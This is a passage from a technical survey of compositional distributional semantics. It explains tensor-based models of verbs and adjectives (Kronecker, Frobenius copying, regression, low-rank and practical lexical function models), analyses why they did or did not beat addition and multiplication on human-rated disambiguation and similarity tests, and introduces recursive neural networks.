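The relational matrix for *chase* ignores the contexts in which *chase* itself occurs. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh (2011), in *Experimenting with Transitive Verbs in a DisCoCat*, tried the reverse, taking the verb's ordinary context vector and expanding it into a matrix. Putting the vector on the diagonal, with zeros elsewhere, only reproduces the multiplicative model. They also tried the diagonal with ones elsewhere, and the tensor product of the vector with itself. The last of these became known as the Kronecker model:

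sentence = (verb ⊗ verb) ⊙ (subject ⊗ object)

With the earlier toy vectors, *chase* is (3, 2), so its matrix has rows (9, 6) and (6, 4). If *dogs* is (1, 5) and *cats* is (4, 0), *dogs chase cats* becomes the matrix with rows (36, 0) and (120, 0), while *cats chase dogs* becomes the matrix with rows (36, 120) and (0, 0).

The two sentences differ, but only because subject ⊗ object differs from object ⊗ subject. The verb's matrix is symmetric, so it weights both nouns in the same way. This is strange for *eat*, whose subjects are mostly animals and whose objects are mostly food. The Kronecker model also keeps the relational model's separate sentence spaces, but it needs only one vector per verb and no examples of subjects and objects. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh called such encodings "possibly ad-hoc" and were surprised when this one beat the relational matrix in their test.

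### Copying an index

*Reasoning about Meaning in Natural Language with Compact Closed Categories* (2014) restores the single sentence space by giving sentences the same space as nouns. The verb should then be a third-order tensor, but the relational matrix has only two indices. The Frobenius copying operation supplies the third by duplicating either the subject's index or the object's:

copy-subject: sentence = subject ⊙ (VERB × object)

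copy-object: sentence = object ⊙ (VERBᵀ × subject)

VERBᵀ is VERB with its rows and columns swapped. Copying places a flat matrix diagonally inside a cube. With 2,000-entry vectors, the cube has 8 billion entries, but only 4 million can be non-zero, and the formulas can be computed without building it.

Milajevs and colleagues, who use the two names the other way round, also list three combinations: the sum of the two results, their entry-by-entry product and their tensor product. We can compare all five using the small CHASE matrix with rows (0.3, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.1), where *dogs* is (1, 0) and *cats* is (0, 1):

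| | dogs chase cats | cats chase dogs |
|---|---|---|
| copy-subject | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.2) |
| copy-object | (0, 0.9) | (0.2, 0) |
| sum | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| entry-by-entry product | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| tensor product | rows (0, 0.81), (0, 0) | rows (0, 0), (0.04, 0) |

Copy-subject represents *dogs chase cats* as a kind of dog, and copy-object represents it as a kind of cat. The copy-subject formula is also the formula for *dogs that chase cats* in the Frobenius treatment of relative pronouns. When nouns and sentences share one space in this way, a statement about dogs has the same representation as a description of them.

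The combinations have their own problems. In this example, the sum points in the same direction for both sentences, so a cosine can't distinguish them, even though either part alone would. The tensor product does distinguish them, but it puts transitive sentences back into N ⊗ N.

A full third-order tensor gives the same result whether the verb combines first with its subject or with its object. Copying requires a choice of which index to duplicate, and the theory doesn't determine which. The 2014 paper favoured copy-object for its task because it scored best. It said the choice should disappear once researchers could learn full tensors, but that for now "we do not have the technology".

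They also showed that the multiplicative model fits the same scheme. If we place a verb's ordinary vector along the main diagonal of a cube and fill the rest with zeros, contracting the cube with the two noun vectors gives subject ⊙ verb ⊙ object. This tensor has the type that grammar requires of a transitive verb, but the result is the same whatever order the words are in.

### Fitting a matrix to phrases

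All these constructions build sentences from their words, without looking at how the sentences are used. Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli took the opposite approach in 2010. A phrase such as *old dog* occurs often enough in a large corpus that we can count its contexts as if it were a single word. This gives an observed vector for the phrase, and they looked for a matrix that would produce it from the vector for *dog*. For each adjective, they chose the matrix A that makes

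Σ ‖A × nounᵢ − phraseᵢ‖²

as small as possible, where the sum runs over the nouns that occur with the adjective. This is ordinary linear regression, with a separate regression for each row of the matrix. It needs no hand-labelled data, since the corpus supplies both the nouns and the phrases.

Suppose again that vectors have two entries, with *dog* as (1, 5) and *cat* as (4, 0), and that the corpus gives (0.5, 5.3) for *old dog* and (2, 1.2) for *old cat*. The matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (0.3, 1) reproduces both phrase vectors exactly, but some matrix would have done so whatever those two vectors had been. A third noun provides the first test. If *hyena* is (1, 2), the matrix predicts (0.5, 2.3) for *old hyena*. If the corpus gives something else, no matrix fits all three phrases, and regression finds the closest overall fit.

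Baroni and Zamparelli made this comparison with a corpus of 2.8 billion words. *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* reports that the observed phrase vector was among the 170 nearest neighbours of the composed one in half the cases, and outside the nearest 1,000 in a quarter of the cases.

Too little data is one possible explanation, but the survey quotes the linguist Stephen Pulman's remark that a corpus of this size already contains thousands of times more words than a ten-year-old has heard. The survey also raises the possibility that adjectives aren't linear functions. The two explanations are hard to separate because noise in the observed vectors would cause errors even in a model with exactly the right form.

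This approach keeps more of the theory than the relational model does. An adjective is a full matrix that can turn any property of the noun into any other, and *old dog* stays in the same space as *dog*. But the modeller can no longer choose what a phrase vector represents, because the vector has to predict the contexts in which the phrase occurs. That is a sensible aim for *old dog* but less obviously so for a whole sentence. Learning an adjective's matrix also requires enough observed phrases containing that adjective.

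### Regression in two steps

Grefenstette, Dinu and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-Step Regression Learning for Compositional Distributional Semantics*, extended the method to transitive verbs. To learn *eat*, they first fitted a separate matrix for each verb phrase, such as *eat meat* or *eat pie*. The matrix for *eat pie* turns a subject's vector into the observed vector for the sentence. They then ran a second regression with the objects' vectors as inputs and the matrices from the first step as outputs. This produced a third-order tensor for *eat* that turns the vector for *pie* into the matrix for *eat pie*.

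This procedure finally gives transitive verbs the shape the theory requires. Intransitive verbs become matrices that map into the same sentence space, so *kids sing* and *kids sing songs* are comparable again. One more round of regression could in principle extend the procedure to verbs with three arguments.

Learning verb tensors takes a lot of data. Grefenstette and colleagues began with about 2.8 billion words from the web, Wikipedia and the British National Corpus, and counted how often nouns, verbs and phrases occurred near each of 10,000 common words. A transitive verb's tensor at that size would have had a trillion entries, so they compressed the vectors to 300 dimensions. They had, on average, 324 verb phrases per transitive verb, with 15 subjects for each, or about 4,900 sentences per verb. Determining a full tensor would have taken 90,000. Their intransitive verbs had 281 examples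 on average, slightly fewer than the 300 needed to determine a 300 × 300 matrix.

The examples therefore weren't enough to determine the numbers. Grefenstette and colleagues used ridge regression, which resolves this by penalizing large entries, though it fits the training examples somewhat less closely.

Because the matrix for *eat pie* was trained by ridge regression, its output for any subject is a weighted sum of the 15 or so sentence vectors used to train it. A subject at right angles to all the training subjects produces a vector of zeros. The tensor has the form of a function, but with so few examples it works much like a blend of known sentences, weighted by how closely their nouns resemble the new ones. Someone who found this tensor inside a network could correctly describe it either as a verb acting on its arguments or as interpolation between stored examples.

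### Tensors with fewer numbers

Fried, Polajnar and Clark (2015), in *Low-Rank Tensors for Verbs in Compositional Distributional Semantics*, kept the third-order tensor but limited its complexity. They wrote each verb as a sum of R tensor products:

VERB = a₁ ⊗ m₁ ⊗ b₁ + … + a_R ⊗ m_R ⊗ b_R

A single term would confine all the verb's sentences to one line, as we saw earlier, but additional terms allow particular kinds of subject to matter only with particular kinds of object. For instance, the first toy CHASE tensor has two terms, one multiplying the subject's *barks* score by the object's *runs* score and the other multiplying the subject's *runs* score by the object's *barks* score.

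If noun vectors have N entries and sentence vectors have S, a verb tensor built from R terms needs R × (2N + S) numbers instead of S × N × N. With 100-entry vectors and 50 terms, this is 15,000 numbers instead of a million. *Collaborative Training of Tensors for Compositional Distributional Semantics* (2016) also relies on this reduction.

Fried and colleagues took about 150,000 subject–verb–object combinations from Wikipedia, covering 345 verbs, with at most 600 combinations per verb. They made one set of vectors by counting the contexts of each combination, leaving out the verb itself, and a second set with a network trained to predict those contexts. They used gradient descent to bring the composed vectors closer to the observed ones. For the low-rank tensors, they adjusted the a, m and b vectors in turn, holding the other two sets fixed. They held back a tenth of the examples and stopped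 training when the error on these began to rise. The small tensors trained at least twice as fast as the full ones and, with enough terms, did about as well in tests against human judgements.

This doesn't necessarily mean that verbs are simple. On average, each verb had about 435 examples of 100 numbers each, or 43,500 numbers. That is more than the 15,000 in a 50-term tensor but far fewer than the million in a full one. The full tensor could have represented much more complicated relations between subjects and objects, but there was too little data to determine them.

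The low-rank formula also brings back a familiar operation. Collecting the a vectors into a matrix A, the b vectors into B and the m vectors into M gives:

sentence = Mᵀ × ((A × subject) ⊙ (B × object))

The verb first re-expresses each noun on axes specific to that verb, then multiplies the results entry by entry and maps the product into the sentence space. This resembles the multiplicative model, but the axes are learned and can differ between subject and object, so word order can matter.

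A more drastic way to use fewer numbers is to treat the subject and object separately. Fried and colleagues describe a version from *Reducing Dimensions of Tensors in Type-Driven Distributional Semantics* (Polajnar, Fǎgǎrǎşan and Clark, 2014), in which one matrix handles the verb and its subject and another the verb and its object. The sentence vector has only two numbers, which represent how plausible or implausible the sentence is. A final softmax step turns the scores into probabilities and lets the subject and object interact to some extent.

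The practical lexical function model of Paperno, Pham and Baroni (2014) drops even that interaction. It gives a transitive verb one ordinary vector and two matrices, and adds the results:

dogs chase cats = chase + CHASE_subject × dogs + CHASE_object × cats

With 300-entry vectors, this takes 180,300 numbers per verb instead of 27 million. All sentences share one space, and the same verb can occur with or without an object, because a missing noun just removes one term. Word order still matters because the two matrices differ.

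In this model, a verb's effect on its subject can no longer depend on its object. Replacing *dogs* with *hyenas* changes the sentence vector by CHASE_subject × (hyenas − dogs), whether the object is *cats*, *buses* or *a dream*. A tensor product representation behaves the same way, and for a fixed verb the model is a linear transformation of one, plus a constant vector. A model from the function-and-argument tradition can therefore produce the same pattern of substitutions as one that binds fillers to roles. Finding that pattern in a network would not show which of the two it was designed to be, if it was designed to be either.

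### Predicting the context directly

Regression requires an observed vector for every training phrase, so it has to discard combinations that occur only once or twice. Wijnholds, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2020) avoided this by adapting skip-gram, a standard method for learning word vectors. Ordinary skip-gram adjusts a word's vector so that it has a high inner product with the vectors of words in its context and a low one with those of randomly chosen words. The adapted version replaces the word's vector with the composed vector and adjusts the entries of the verb's tensor. Every occurrence of *dogs chase cats* can then contribute directly to training, without an observed vector for the whole sentence.

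Wijnholds and colleagues trained transitive verbs both as third-order tensors, which take the subject and object together, and as matrices, which take one noun at a time. The tensor version keeps the theory's shapes and contractions without copying indices or building an intermediate matrix for each verb phrase. But the tensors are no smaller, and the sentence vectors still represent whatever helps predict context, which may not include who did what to whom. There is also no observed sentence vector to compare with the composed one, so evaluating the composition requires another test, such as asking people which sentences have similar meanings.

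## Did grammar-based composition beat adding and multiplying?

Tensors built from the grammar often scored higher than sums and products of word vectors at picking the right sense of an ambiguous verb, but addition usually did at least as well at judging how similar two sentences are. Neither result is strong evidence about grammar, because a model could pass most of these tests without any information about which noun was the subject.

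### Ambiguous verbs

Later tests followed the design of one that Mitchell and Lapata adapted in 2008 from the psychologist Walter Kintsch. They took 15 ambiguous intransitive verbs and gave each one two synonyms with different meanings. For example, *glow* can mean *beam* when a face glows or *burn* when a fire does, so people should find *the face glowed* closer to *the face beamed* than to *the face burned*. People rated 120 such pairs of sentences from 1 (very different) to 7 (almost identical).

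A model scores each of the same pairs by the cosine between the two sentence vectors. Spearman's ρ measures how well the model's ranking of the pairs matches the human ranking. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The usual ceiling for ρ is the average agreement between two people's ratings, which was only 0.40 here.

The additive model scored 0.04, worse than comparing the verbs alone (0.08). The multiplicative model scored 0.17, and so did the relational model that Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh tested in 2011. The tie is unsurprising because, for an intransitive verb, both models multiply the noun's vector by the verb's and differ only in where the verb's vector comes from. *A Compositional Distributional Semantics, Two Concrete Constructions, and some Experimental Evaluations* (Sadrzadeh and Grefenstette, 2011) acknowledges that with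 so little context the two methods become very similar.

Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh therefore wrote a transitive version, where the subjects and objects might reveal differences between the models. They chose 10 common verbs, with two synonyms and 10 contexts for each, which makes 200 pairs. (Sadrzadeh and Grefenstette describe 20 verbs and 400 pairs, but report the same scores.) For instance, *showed* is closer to *expressed* than to *pictured* in *the table showed the result*, but the reverse is true in *the map showed the location*. Twenty-five people rated the pairs.

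Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh then ran the same test on matrices made from the verb's own vector. The scores from both papers were:

| Model | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|
| verb alone | 0.16 |
| additive | 0.05 |
| multiplicative | 0.17 |
| verb's vector on a diagonal, zeros elsewhere | 0.17 |
| verb's vector on a diagonal, ones elsewhere | 0.08 |
| relational | 0.21 |
| Kronecker | 0.28 |
| agreement between people | 0.62 |

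The relational model beat multiplication by a statistically significant margin, which Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh took as a sign that their approach benefited from more complex sentences. The simpler Kronecker model then outperformed the relational model.

### Why the Kronecker model won

Write v for the verb's vector, s for the subject's and o for the object's. Each entry of the Kronecker model's sentence matrix is vᵢ × vⱼ × sᵢ × oⱼ, which we can regroup as (vᵢ × sᵢ) × (vⱼ × oⱼ). In other words:

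(v ⊗ v) ⊙ (s ⊗ o) = (v ⊙ s) ⊗ (v ⊙ o)

The model multiplies the verb with the subject, multiplies the verb with the object, and takes the tensor product of the two results. The cosine of two tensor products is the product of the cosines of their parts. So if two sentences have the same nouns but different verbs, v and w, then:

similarity = cos(v ⊙ s, w ⊙ s) × cos(v ⊙ o, w ⊙ o)

Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh published this derivation in 2015 and described the model as "effectively a parallel application of the Multiply model".

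We can try it on *the report drew attention*. Suppose there are two contexts, *picture* and *interest*, and that *draw* is (2, 2), *attract* is (1, 3), *depict* is (4, 1), *report* is (1, 3) and *attention* is (1, 4). The similarities to *draw* are then:

| | with *report* | with *attention* | Kronecker (product of the two) | multiplicative (all three words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *attract* | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
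| *depict* | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Both models score *attract* higher. If we swap the nouns, so that attention draws the report, the two factors in the Kronecker model also swap, and their product stays the same. The Kronecker model, which had the highest score in this test, therefore did not benefit from information about which noun was the subject.

The Kronecker model is still somewhat sensitive to word order. With the earlier toy vectors, it gives *dogs chase cats* and *cats chase dogs* a similarity of only 0.08. But the test contained no pairs like that, because the two sentences in each pair always had the same subject and the same object.

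The same algebra explains the 0.17 for the diagonal matrix with zeros. Multiplying that matrix by s ⊗ o leaves vᵢ × sᵢ × oᵢ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is the multiplicative model's vector written along a diagonal, so every cosine is the same as in that model. With ones instead of zeros, the verb affects only 2,000 of the 4 million entries. The rest depend only on the nouns, which are the same in both sentences, so almost every pair looks similar.

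The Kronecker model probably did better than plain multiplication because it loses less information when the vectors have many zeros. When two sentences share their nouns, the multiplicative model in effect compares the two verbs after weighting each context by (sᵢ × oᵢ)², so a context counts only if it occurs with both the subject and the object. The Kronecker model compares the verbs once in the subject's contexts and once in the object's. Spearman's ρ depends only on the order of the pairs, so the wider gap between *attract* and *depict* in the table is not an advantage in itself.

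Swapping the nouns would change the relational model's similarities, because its matrix treats subjects and objects differently. That distinction might have helped, since people draw swords but swords rarely draw people, yet the relational model scored lower than Kronecker. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh had already conceded in their first 2011 paper that the existing experiments didn't directly measure sensitivity to syntax.

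### New ratings and longer sentences

In 2013, Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh had 50 new people rate the transitive pairs. The relational model no longer beat the multiplicative model on these ratings, as both scored 0.16. Addition scored 0.10 and the Kronecker model scored 0.26.

They also added a baseline that doesn't compare meanings. It adds up the log-probabilities of the two sentences under a simple language model, which estimates how likely each word is to follow the previous one. This baseline also scored 0.16. It works because of how the test pairs were built. A synonym that doesn't suit the context, as in *the man attracted the sword*, tends to make an improbable sentence, and people tend to rate that pair low.

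A third test added adjectives to the nouns, as in *the statistical table showed the good result*. The ceiling was 0.48. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh tried several ways of combining each adjective with its noun, and these are the best scores for each treatment of the verb:

| Model | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|
| verb alone | 0.20 |
| additive | 0.10 |
| multiplicative | 0.20 |
| relational | 0.19 |
| Kronecker | 0.27 |

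One of the methods tested for adjectives used a vector observed in the corpus for the whole phrase, such as *good result*, instead of composing one. Combined with a multiplicative verb, this scored 0.05, compared with 0.20 when the adjective and noun vectors were multiplied. Regression models are trained to reproduce observed phrase vectors, so a model that copies them well may still do badly on a test.

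Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh concluded from the three experiments that grammar-based models become more reliable, relative to their rivals, as sentences grow more complex. I think only the Kronecker scores support this. The relational model scored 0.17, 0.16 and 0.19 on the three tests, and on the third it scored slightly below the verb alone. The Kronecker model needs a parse to find the verb's two nouns, but on these pairs it would have given the same answers if the parser had swapped subject and object.

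### Other vectors and another task

Milajevs and colleagues made a much broader comparison in 2014, testing seven tensor models with three sets of word vectors. The first set came from counts in the British National Corpus, with a separate axis for each context word. The second came from counts in a much larger web corpus, compressed from 2,000 dimensions to 300. The third, also with 300 dimensions, came from a neural network trained on news text to predict neighbouring words.

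They used the transitive disambiguation test and a sentence similarity test. The similarity test was based on 108 pairs of verb phrases that Mitchell and Lapata collected in 2010. The pairs ranged from close matches (*produce effect* and *achieve result*) to unrelated phrases (*use knowledge* and *provide system*). Kartsaklis and Sadrzadeh had extended the phrases into full sentences, such as *drug produces effect* and *medication achieves result*.

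| Model | Disambiguation: counts | Disambiguation: compressed | Disambiguation: neural | Similarity: counts | Similarity: compressed | Similarity: neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verb alone | 0.212 | 0.325 | 0.107 | 0.491 | 0.602 | 0.561 |
| additive | 0.103 | 0.275 | 0.149 | 0.682 | 0.732 | 0.689 |
| multiplicative | 0.348 | 0.041 | 0.095 | 0.597 | 0.321 | 0.341 |
| Kronecker | 0.304 | 0.176 | 0.117 | 0.581 | 0.408 | 0.561 |
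| relational | 0.285 | 0.341 | 0.362 | 0.558 | 0.437 | 0.618 |
| copy-subject | 0.089 | 0.317 | 0.131 | 0.370 | 0.448 | 0.405 |
| copy-object | 0.334 | 0.331 | 0.456 | 0.571 | 0.306 | 0.655 |
| sum of the copies | 0.261 | 0.344 | 0.359 | 0.566 | 0.460 | 0.585 |
| entry-by-entry product of the copies | 0.233 | 0.341 | 0.239 | 0.525 | 0.226 | 0.387 |
| tensor product of the copies | 0.284 | 0.350 | 0.375 | 0.560 | 0.439 | 0.622 |

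Milajevs and colleagues averaged the human ratings for each pair before calculating the correlation, which Kartsaklis notes gives much higher numbers than treating each rating separately. The 0.304 for Kronecker in this table is therefore not necessarily an improvement on the earlier 0.28. Kartsaklis also reprints the neural disambiguation scores under the same model names, but with the formulas for the two copying models swapped. His version fits his other results, so the original formulas are probably a misprint, and copy-object in this table most likely means object ⊙ (VERBᵀ × subject).

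On disambiguation, tensor models had a clear advantage with neural vectors, where copy-object scored 0.456 and addition scored 0.149. With plain counts, multiplication was best. With compressed counts, the best tensor model scored 0.350, only slightly above the verb alone at 0.325.

The Kronecker model's success depended on the vectors. Its score fell from 0.304 with plain counts to 0.176 and 0.117 with the other two sets, and the multiplicative model's fell even further. Both models use the nouns to decide which axes matter when comparing the verbs. This makes sense when each axis is a context word, but the individual axes of compressed and neural vectors may not mean anything. This can't fully explain the drops, because the relational model also multiplies entry by entry and its score went up. The three sets of vectors also came from different corpora.

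On sentence similarity, addition was best in all three columns. With compressed counts, every tensor model scored below the verb alone. The task suits addition because in a pair like *drug produces effect* and *medication achieves result*, each word has a close counterpart in the other sentence, so the sums are similar too. Addition would have trouble with two sentences that use the same words in different roles, but this task didn't test that.

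When Kartsaklis tested the original verb phrases, the order was different but the scores were close: 0.340 for copy-subject, 0.315 for multiplication, 0.310 for the verb alone and 0.291 for addition. The ceiling was 0.55.

### Beyond three-word sentences

Milajevs and colleagues also tried two larger tasks, but only with addition and multiplication, because the tensor models could efficiently handle only sentences with a fixed structure. One task was to decide whether two sentences from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus mean the same thing. They counted a pair as a paraphrase if the cosine between its two sentence vectors exceeded a threshold, which they chose on 2,000 training pairs and tested on 1,726 others. Adding neural vectors gave an accuracy of 0.73. The best system at the time, which combined eight measures from machine translation with three classifiers, reached 0.77.

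The other task was to label utterances in telephone conversations by their function. Adding neural vectors gave an accuracy of 0.63, compared with 0.60 for a baseline that used only the words present. Addition beat multiplication with every set of vectors on both tasks. Milajevs and colleagues also quote Blacoe and Lapata (2012), who concluded from an earlier comparison that "shallow approaches are as good as more computationally intensive alternatives" for phrase similarity and paraphrase detection.

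These results show the practical difficulty of needing a separate tensor for every verb, adjective and preposition. Addition works on any string of words that have vectors. The results provide no direct evidence about tensors, since nobody ran them.

To test less rigid phrases without human ratings, Kartsaklis and Sadrzadeh took 112 words from a children's dictionary and checked whether the composed vector of a definition was closest to the word it defined. *Young horse*, for example, should be close to *foal*. For nouns, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.16 for addition, 0.19 for multiplication and 0.21 for a model based on Frobenius copying. For verbs, the scores were 0.23, 0.26 and 0.27.

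They then reversed the task by ranking all the definitions for each word. The Frobenius model put the right definition first for 25 of the 72 nouns, and multiplication did so for 26. For the 40 verbs, the counts were 8 and 15. Some errors were reasonable, such as choosing *waterproof cover* for *jacket* instead of *short coat*. The Frobenius model's small lead in the first version of the task therefore depended on the direction of the comparison.

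### Was ambiguity the problem?

Kartsaklis argues that composition works badly when a word's vector mixes several meanings. For example, a single vector for *bank* mixes rivers with finance, and a single matrix for *play* mixes football with the flute. To separate the meanings before composing, he grouped each word's contexts into clusters, built a vector or verb matrix for each cluster, and used the other words in the sentence to choose among them.

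He tried this on the verb phrases and on a new set of sentences with verbs whose meanings are clearly unrelated, such as *file*, which can mean *register* or *smooth*:

| Model | Verb phrases: before | Verb phrases: after | Ambiguous verbs: before | Ambiguous verbs: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verb alone | 0.310 | 0.420 | 0.151 | 0.217 |
| additive | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.085 | 0.193 |
| multiplicative | 0.315 | 0.448 | 0.131 | 0.137 |
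| copy-subject | 0.340 | 0.367 | 0.035 | 0.117 |
| copy-object | 0.290 | 0.393 | 0.033 | 0.095 |
| agreement between people | 0.550 | | 0.383 | |

Separating the meanings of ambiguous words helped every model, so ambiguity was a problem, but it doesn't explain why the tensor models did worse than addition and multiplication. On verb phrases, addition gained 0.145, while the two copying models gained 0.027 and 0.103 and ended up behind both addition and multiplication.

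On the ambiguous verbs, the best method after disambiguation was to compare the verbs alone, without composing the sentences. Kartsaklis accepts that "no composition is actually necessary for this task to be successful". The other words are needed to choose the verb's meaning, but after that, combining them with the verb only adds noise.

The original transitive test of 2011 gave the opposite result. Separating the meanings raised copy-object from 0.241 to 0.262 but lowered addition from 0.127 to 0.047 and multiplication from 0.137 to 0.044. Kartsaklis points out that many verbs in that test have related shades of meaning, as when *say* means *state* or *allege*, and that the synonyms were chosen automatically.

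Kartsaklis also suggests that tensor models catch up with multiplication as sentences get longer. After disambiguation, multiplication led copy-subject by 0.448 to 0.367 on verb phrases. When subjects were added to the same phrases, it led the relational model by only 0.404 to 0.397. This is weak evidence, because the relational and copy-subject models are identical for verb phrases but differ for sentences, where copy-subject scored only 0.337. He also reused the human ratings of the original phrases for the longer sentences, having chosen the subjects to allow this.

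### Was there too little data?

A relational matrix can in principle record which subjects go with which objects, but in practice it may record very little of this. Kartsaklis and Sadrzadeh (2014), in *A Study of Entanglement in a Categorical Framework of Natural Language*, found that several ways of building verb tensors produce tensors that are almost separable, meaning that each is close to a single tensor product.

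To see why this matters, suppose a verb's matrix is exactly a ⊗ b. The copy-subject formula then becomes:

subject ⊙ (VERB × object) = (b · object) × (subject ⊙ a)

Here b · object is an inner product, which is a single number, so the object can lengthen, shorten or reverse the sentence vector but can't otherwise change its direction. With positive vectors, the cosine between two such sentences doesn't depend on their objects. Copy-object has the same problem with subjects instead.

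This may explain why copy-object scored 0.456 on disambiguation with neural vectors and copy-subject only 0.131. Kartsaklis suggests that objects are better clues to a verb's meaning than subjects are, since one can write or publish a book but only write a shopping list. If the matrices were nearly separable, copy-object's good score would come mostly from the verb and its object. The model would still need the grammar to pick out the object, which is more than Kronecker needs on this test, but its score wouldn't be evidence that it had related the object to the subject.

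Kartsaklis and Sadrzadeh report that Frobenius copying reduces the harm, which makes sense because copying preserves one of the nouns. They also describe a machine-learning method that produces less separable tensors.

Regression offers a better test of whether more faithful tensors would help. With Kalchbrenner and Sadrzadeh, Kartsaklis trained a full 300 × 300 matrix for each of 68 verbs on about 22,000 verb phrases in all. That is roughly 324 phrases per verb, just over the minimum needed to determine a matrix. The scores on the verb-phrase similarity test were:

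| Model | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|
| verb alone | 0.331 |
| multiplicative | 0.301 |
| additive | 0.379 |
| regression | 0.349 |
| regression, with a matrix for each meaning | 0.399 |
| observed phrase vectors | 0.403 |
| agreement between people | 0.550 |

The regression models were trained to reproduce the observed phrase vectors, and with separate meanings they came almost as close as the test could detect. Kartsaklis considers this a success, which it is for regression, but it also means that fitting the same targets more closely would barely have improved the results on this test.

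The regression model compares less favourably with addition than the table suggests, because only the regression model used separate meanings. In another experiment, with Cheng and Grefenstette, Kartsaklis also separated the meanings for addition, and addition's score rose from 0.379 to 0.407. The starting scores for addition and multiplication are identical in the two experiments, so they probably used the same vectors. When both methods used separate meanings, then, a full matrix for every meaning of every verb did about as well as adding two vectors.

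Other evidence fits the data explanation better. In *General Estimation and Evaluation of Compositional Distributional Semantic Models*, Dinu, Pham and Baroni (2013) fitted the parameters of all the competing models to observed phrases, so the simple models no longer relied on default weights. The model that treats some words as functions did best in all their tests on short phrases. Function application can therefore do best when there are enough examples and all the models are trained the same way, but the tests didn't establish that it did so by using grammatical roles.

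### Tests that depend on roles

In 2015, Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh listed the weaknesses of their own experiments. The tests did not particularly penalize models that ignored word order. All the sentences in a test also had the same structure, so their words lined up from one sentence to the next, which may have helped the Kronecker model.

Later datasets used more varied sentences. SICK, released in 2014, contains about 10,000 pairs of everyday sentences rated for how related they are. The words in some of them were rearranged, which makes it possible to test whether a model handles word order. A good overall score doesn't prove that it does, because most of the pairs differ in other ways.

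RELPRON, which Rimell and colleagues published in 2016, is closer to the theory of relative pronouns. Models must match a word such as *telescope* with a description such as *device that astronomers use*. Addition was again hard to beat, although a version of the practical lexical function model matched it. The descriptions contain both subject and object relative clauses, so roles vary, but the words *device* and *astronomers* suggest a telescope even without knowing which one uses the other.

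Wijnholds and Sadrzadeh extended the disambiguation and similarity tests to sentences with ellipsis, like *dogs chase cats and hyenas do too*. Models that copied the missing verb phrase into the second half did better than those that left it out. This is evidence that grammatical structure helps, because the missing phrase has to be identified before it can be copied. But copying it helped additive models as well as tensor models, so the benefit of restoring the missing words didn't require any particular way of combining them.

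A more direct test is to reverse the roles. In 2012, Peter Turney suggested copying each test pair, reversing the words of one sentence in the copy, and automatically giving that copy the lowest possible rating. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh preferred to have people rate the reversed sentences. They cite a dataset by Pham and colleagues (2013) with pairs such as *man played guitar* and *guitar played man*, and propose also using pairs where both sentences make sense, such as *man bites dog* and *dog bites man*.

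Human ratings matter here because two sentences are still related when their subject and object are swapped. Turney's automatic rating would reward a model for treating them as completely different. The Kronecker model nearly does this, giving *dogs chase cats* and *cats chase dogs* a similarity of 0.08, while addition gives them 1. The test also needs pairs with the same meaning in a different order, such as *the dog bit the man* and *the man was bitten by the dog*. A model that tracks roles should rate these as similar, but one that only registers word order would wrongly rate them as different.

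## What happens when a network is built around the parse?

Type-driven models need a separate tensor for every verb, and few verbs occur often enough to determine one. A recursive neural network still follows the parse, but it uses one composition function for the whole language and applies it wherever the parse joins two words or phrases. Training adjusts this function and the word vectors together until the network does well at a task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. *Syntax-Aware Multi-Sense Word Embeddings for Deep Compositional Models of Meaning* (Cheng and Kartsaklis, 2015) calls the earlier tensor models "shallow" because their composition step has no parameters of its own.

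The plain version joins two vectors a and b by

p = tanh(W₁ × a + W₂ × b)

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and tanh squashes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. Since p has as many entries as a and b, the network can use it as an input to the next step. For *not very good*, it joins *very* and *good* first, then joins *not* with the result.

Word order matters here because the two matrices differ, but the formula handles negation badly. Increasing an entry of b moves a given entry of p in the same direction whatever a is. *Not* should reverse the effect of *good* and *bad*, but here it can only add to or subtract from the total they contribute to. A network whose vectors have many entries can learn to get around this partly.

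### A matrix for every word, or one tensor for all

Socher, Huval and colleagues (2012), in *Semantic Compositionality through Recursive Matrix-Vector Spaces*, gave every word both a vector and a matrix. When two words meet, each word's matrix acts on the other word's vector:

p = tanh(W₁ × (B × a) + W₂ × (A × b))

A third learned matrix combines the two words' matrices, A and B, into a matrix for the phrase, so the phrase can act on its own neighbours.

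Suppose vectors and matrices are single numbers, W₁ and W₂ are both 1, and we leave out tanh. Let *good* have the vector 1 and *bad* the vector −1, and give both the matrix 1. Let *not* have the vector 0 and the matrix −0.8. Then the vector for *not good* is (1 × 0) + (−0.8 × 1) = −0.8, and the vector for *not bad* is 0.8.

Grammar no longer determines the shape of a word's representation, so the network has to learn that *not* works mainly through its matrix and *good* through its vector. The earlier models are special cases of this one. If we drop tanh and set the noun's matrix to zero, we get the adjective matrices of Baroni and Zamparelli. If we give every word the identity matrix, we get the plain recursive network. With 50-entry vectors, each word's matrix would need 2,500 numbers, so Socher and colleagues restricted the matrices to a form that needs only 350.

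They first tested the network on pairs such as *not awesome*, using it to predict the star ratings of reviews that contained each pair. They measured the divergence between the predicted and actual distributions of stars, where 0 is perfect. Averaging the two word vectors scored 0.103, and so did using only the adverb's matrix and the adjective's vector. The plain recursive network scored 0.093 and the matrix-vector network 0.091. That last gain is tiny because it came mainly from the few test pairs that contained a negation. On whole sentences from film reviews, the matrix-vector network classified 79.0% correctly as positive or negative, compared with 77.7% for an earlier recursive network.

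Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, replaced the word matrices with a single third-order tensor V. If x is the vector made by stacking a on top of b, then

p = tanh(xᵀVx + W × x)

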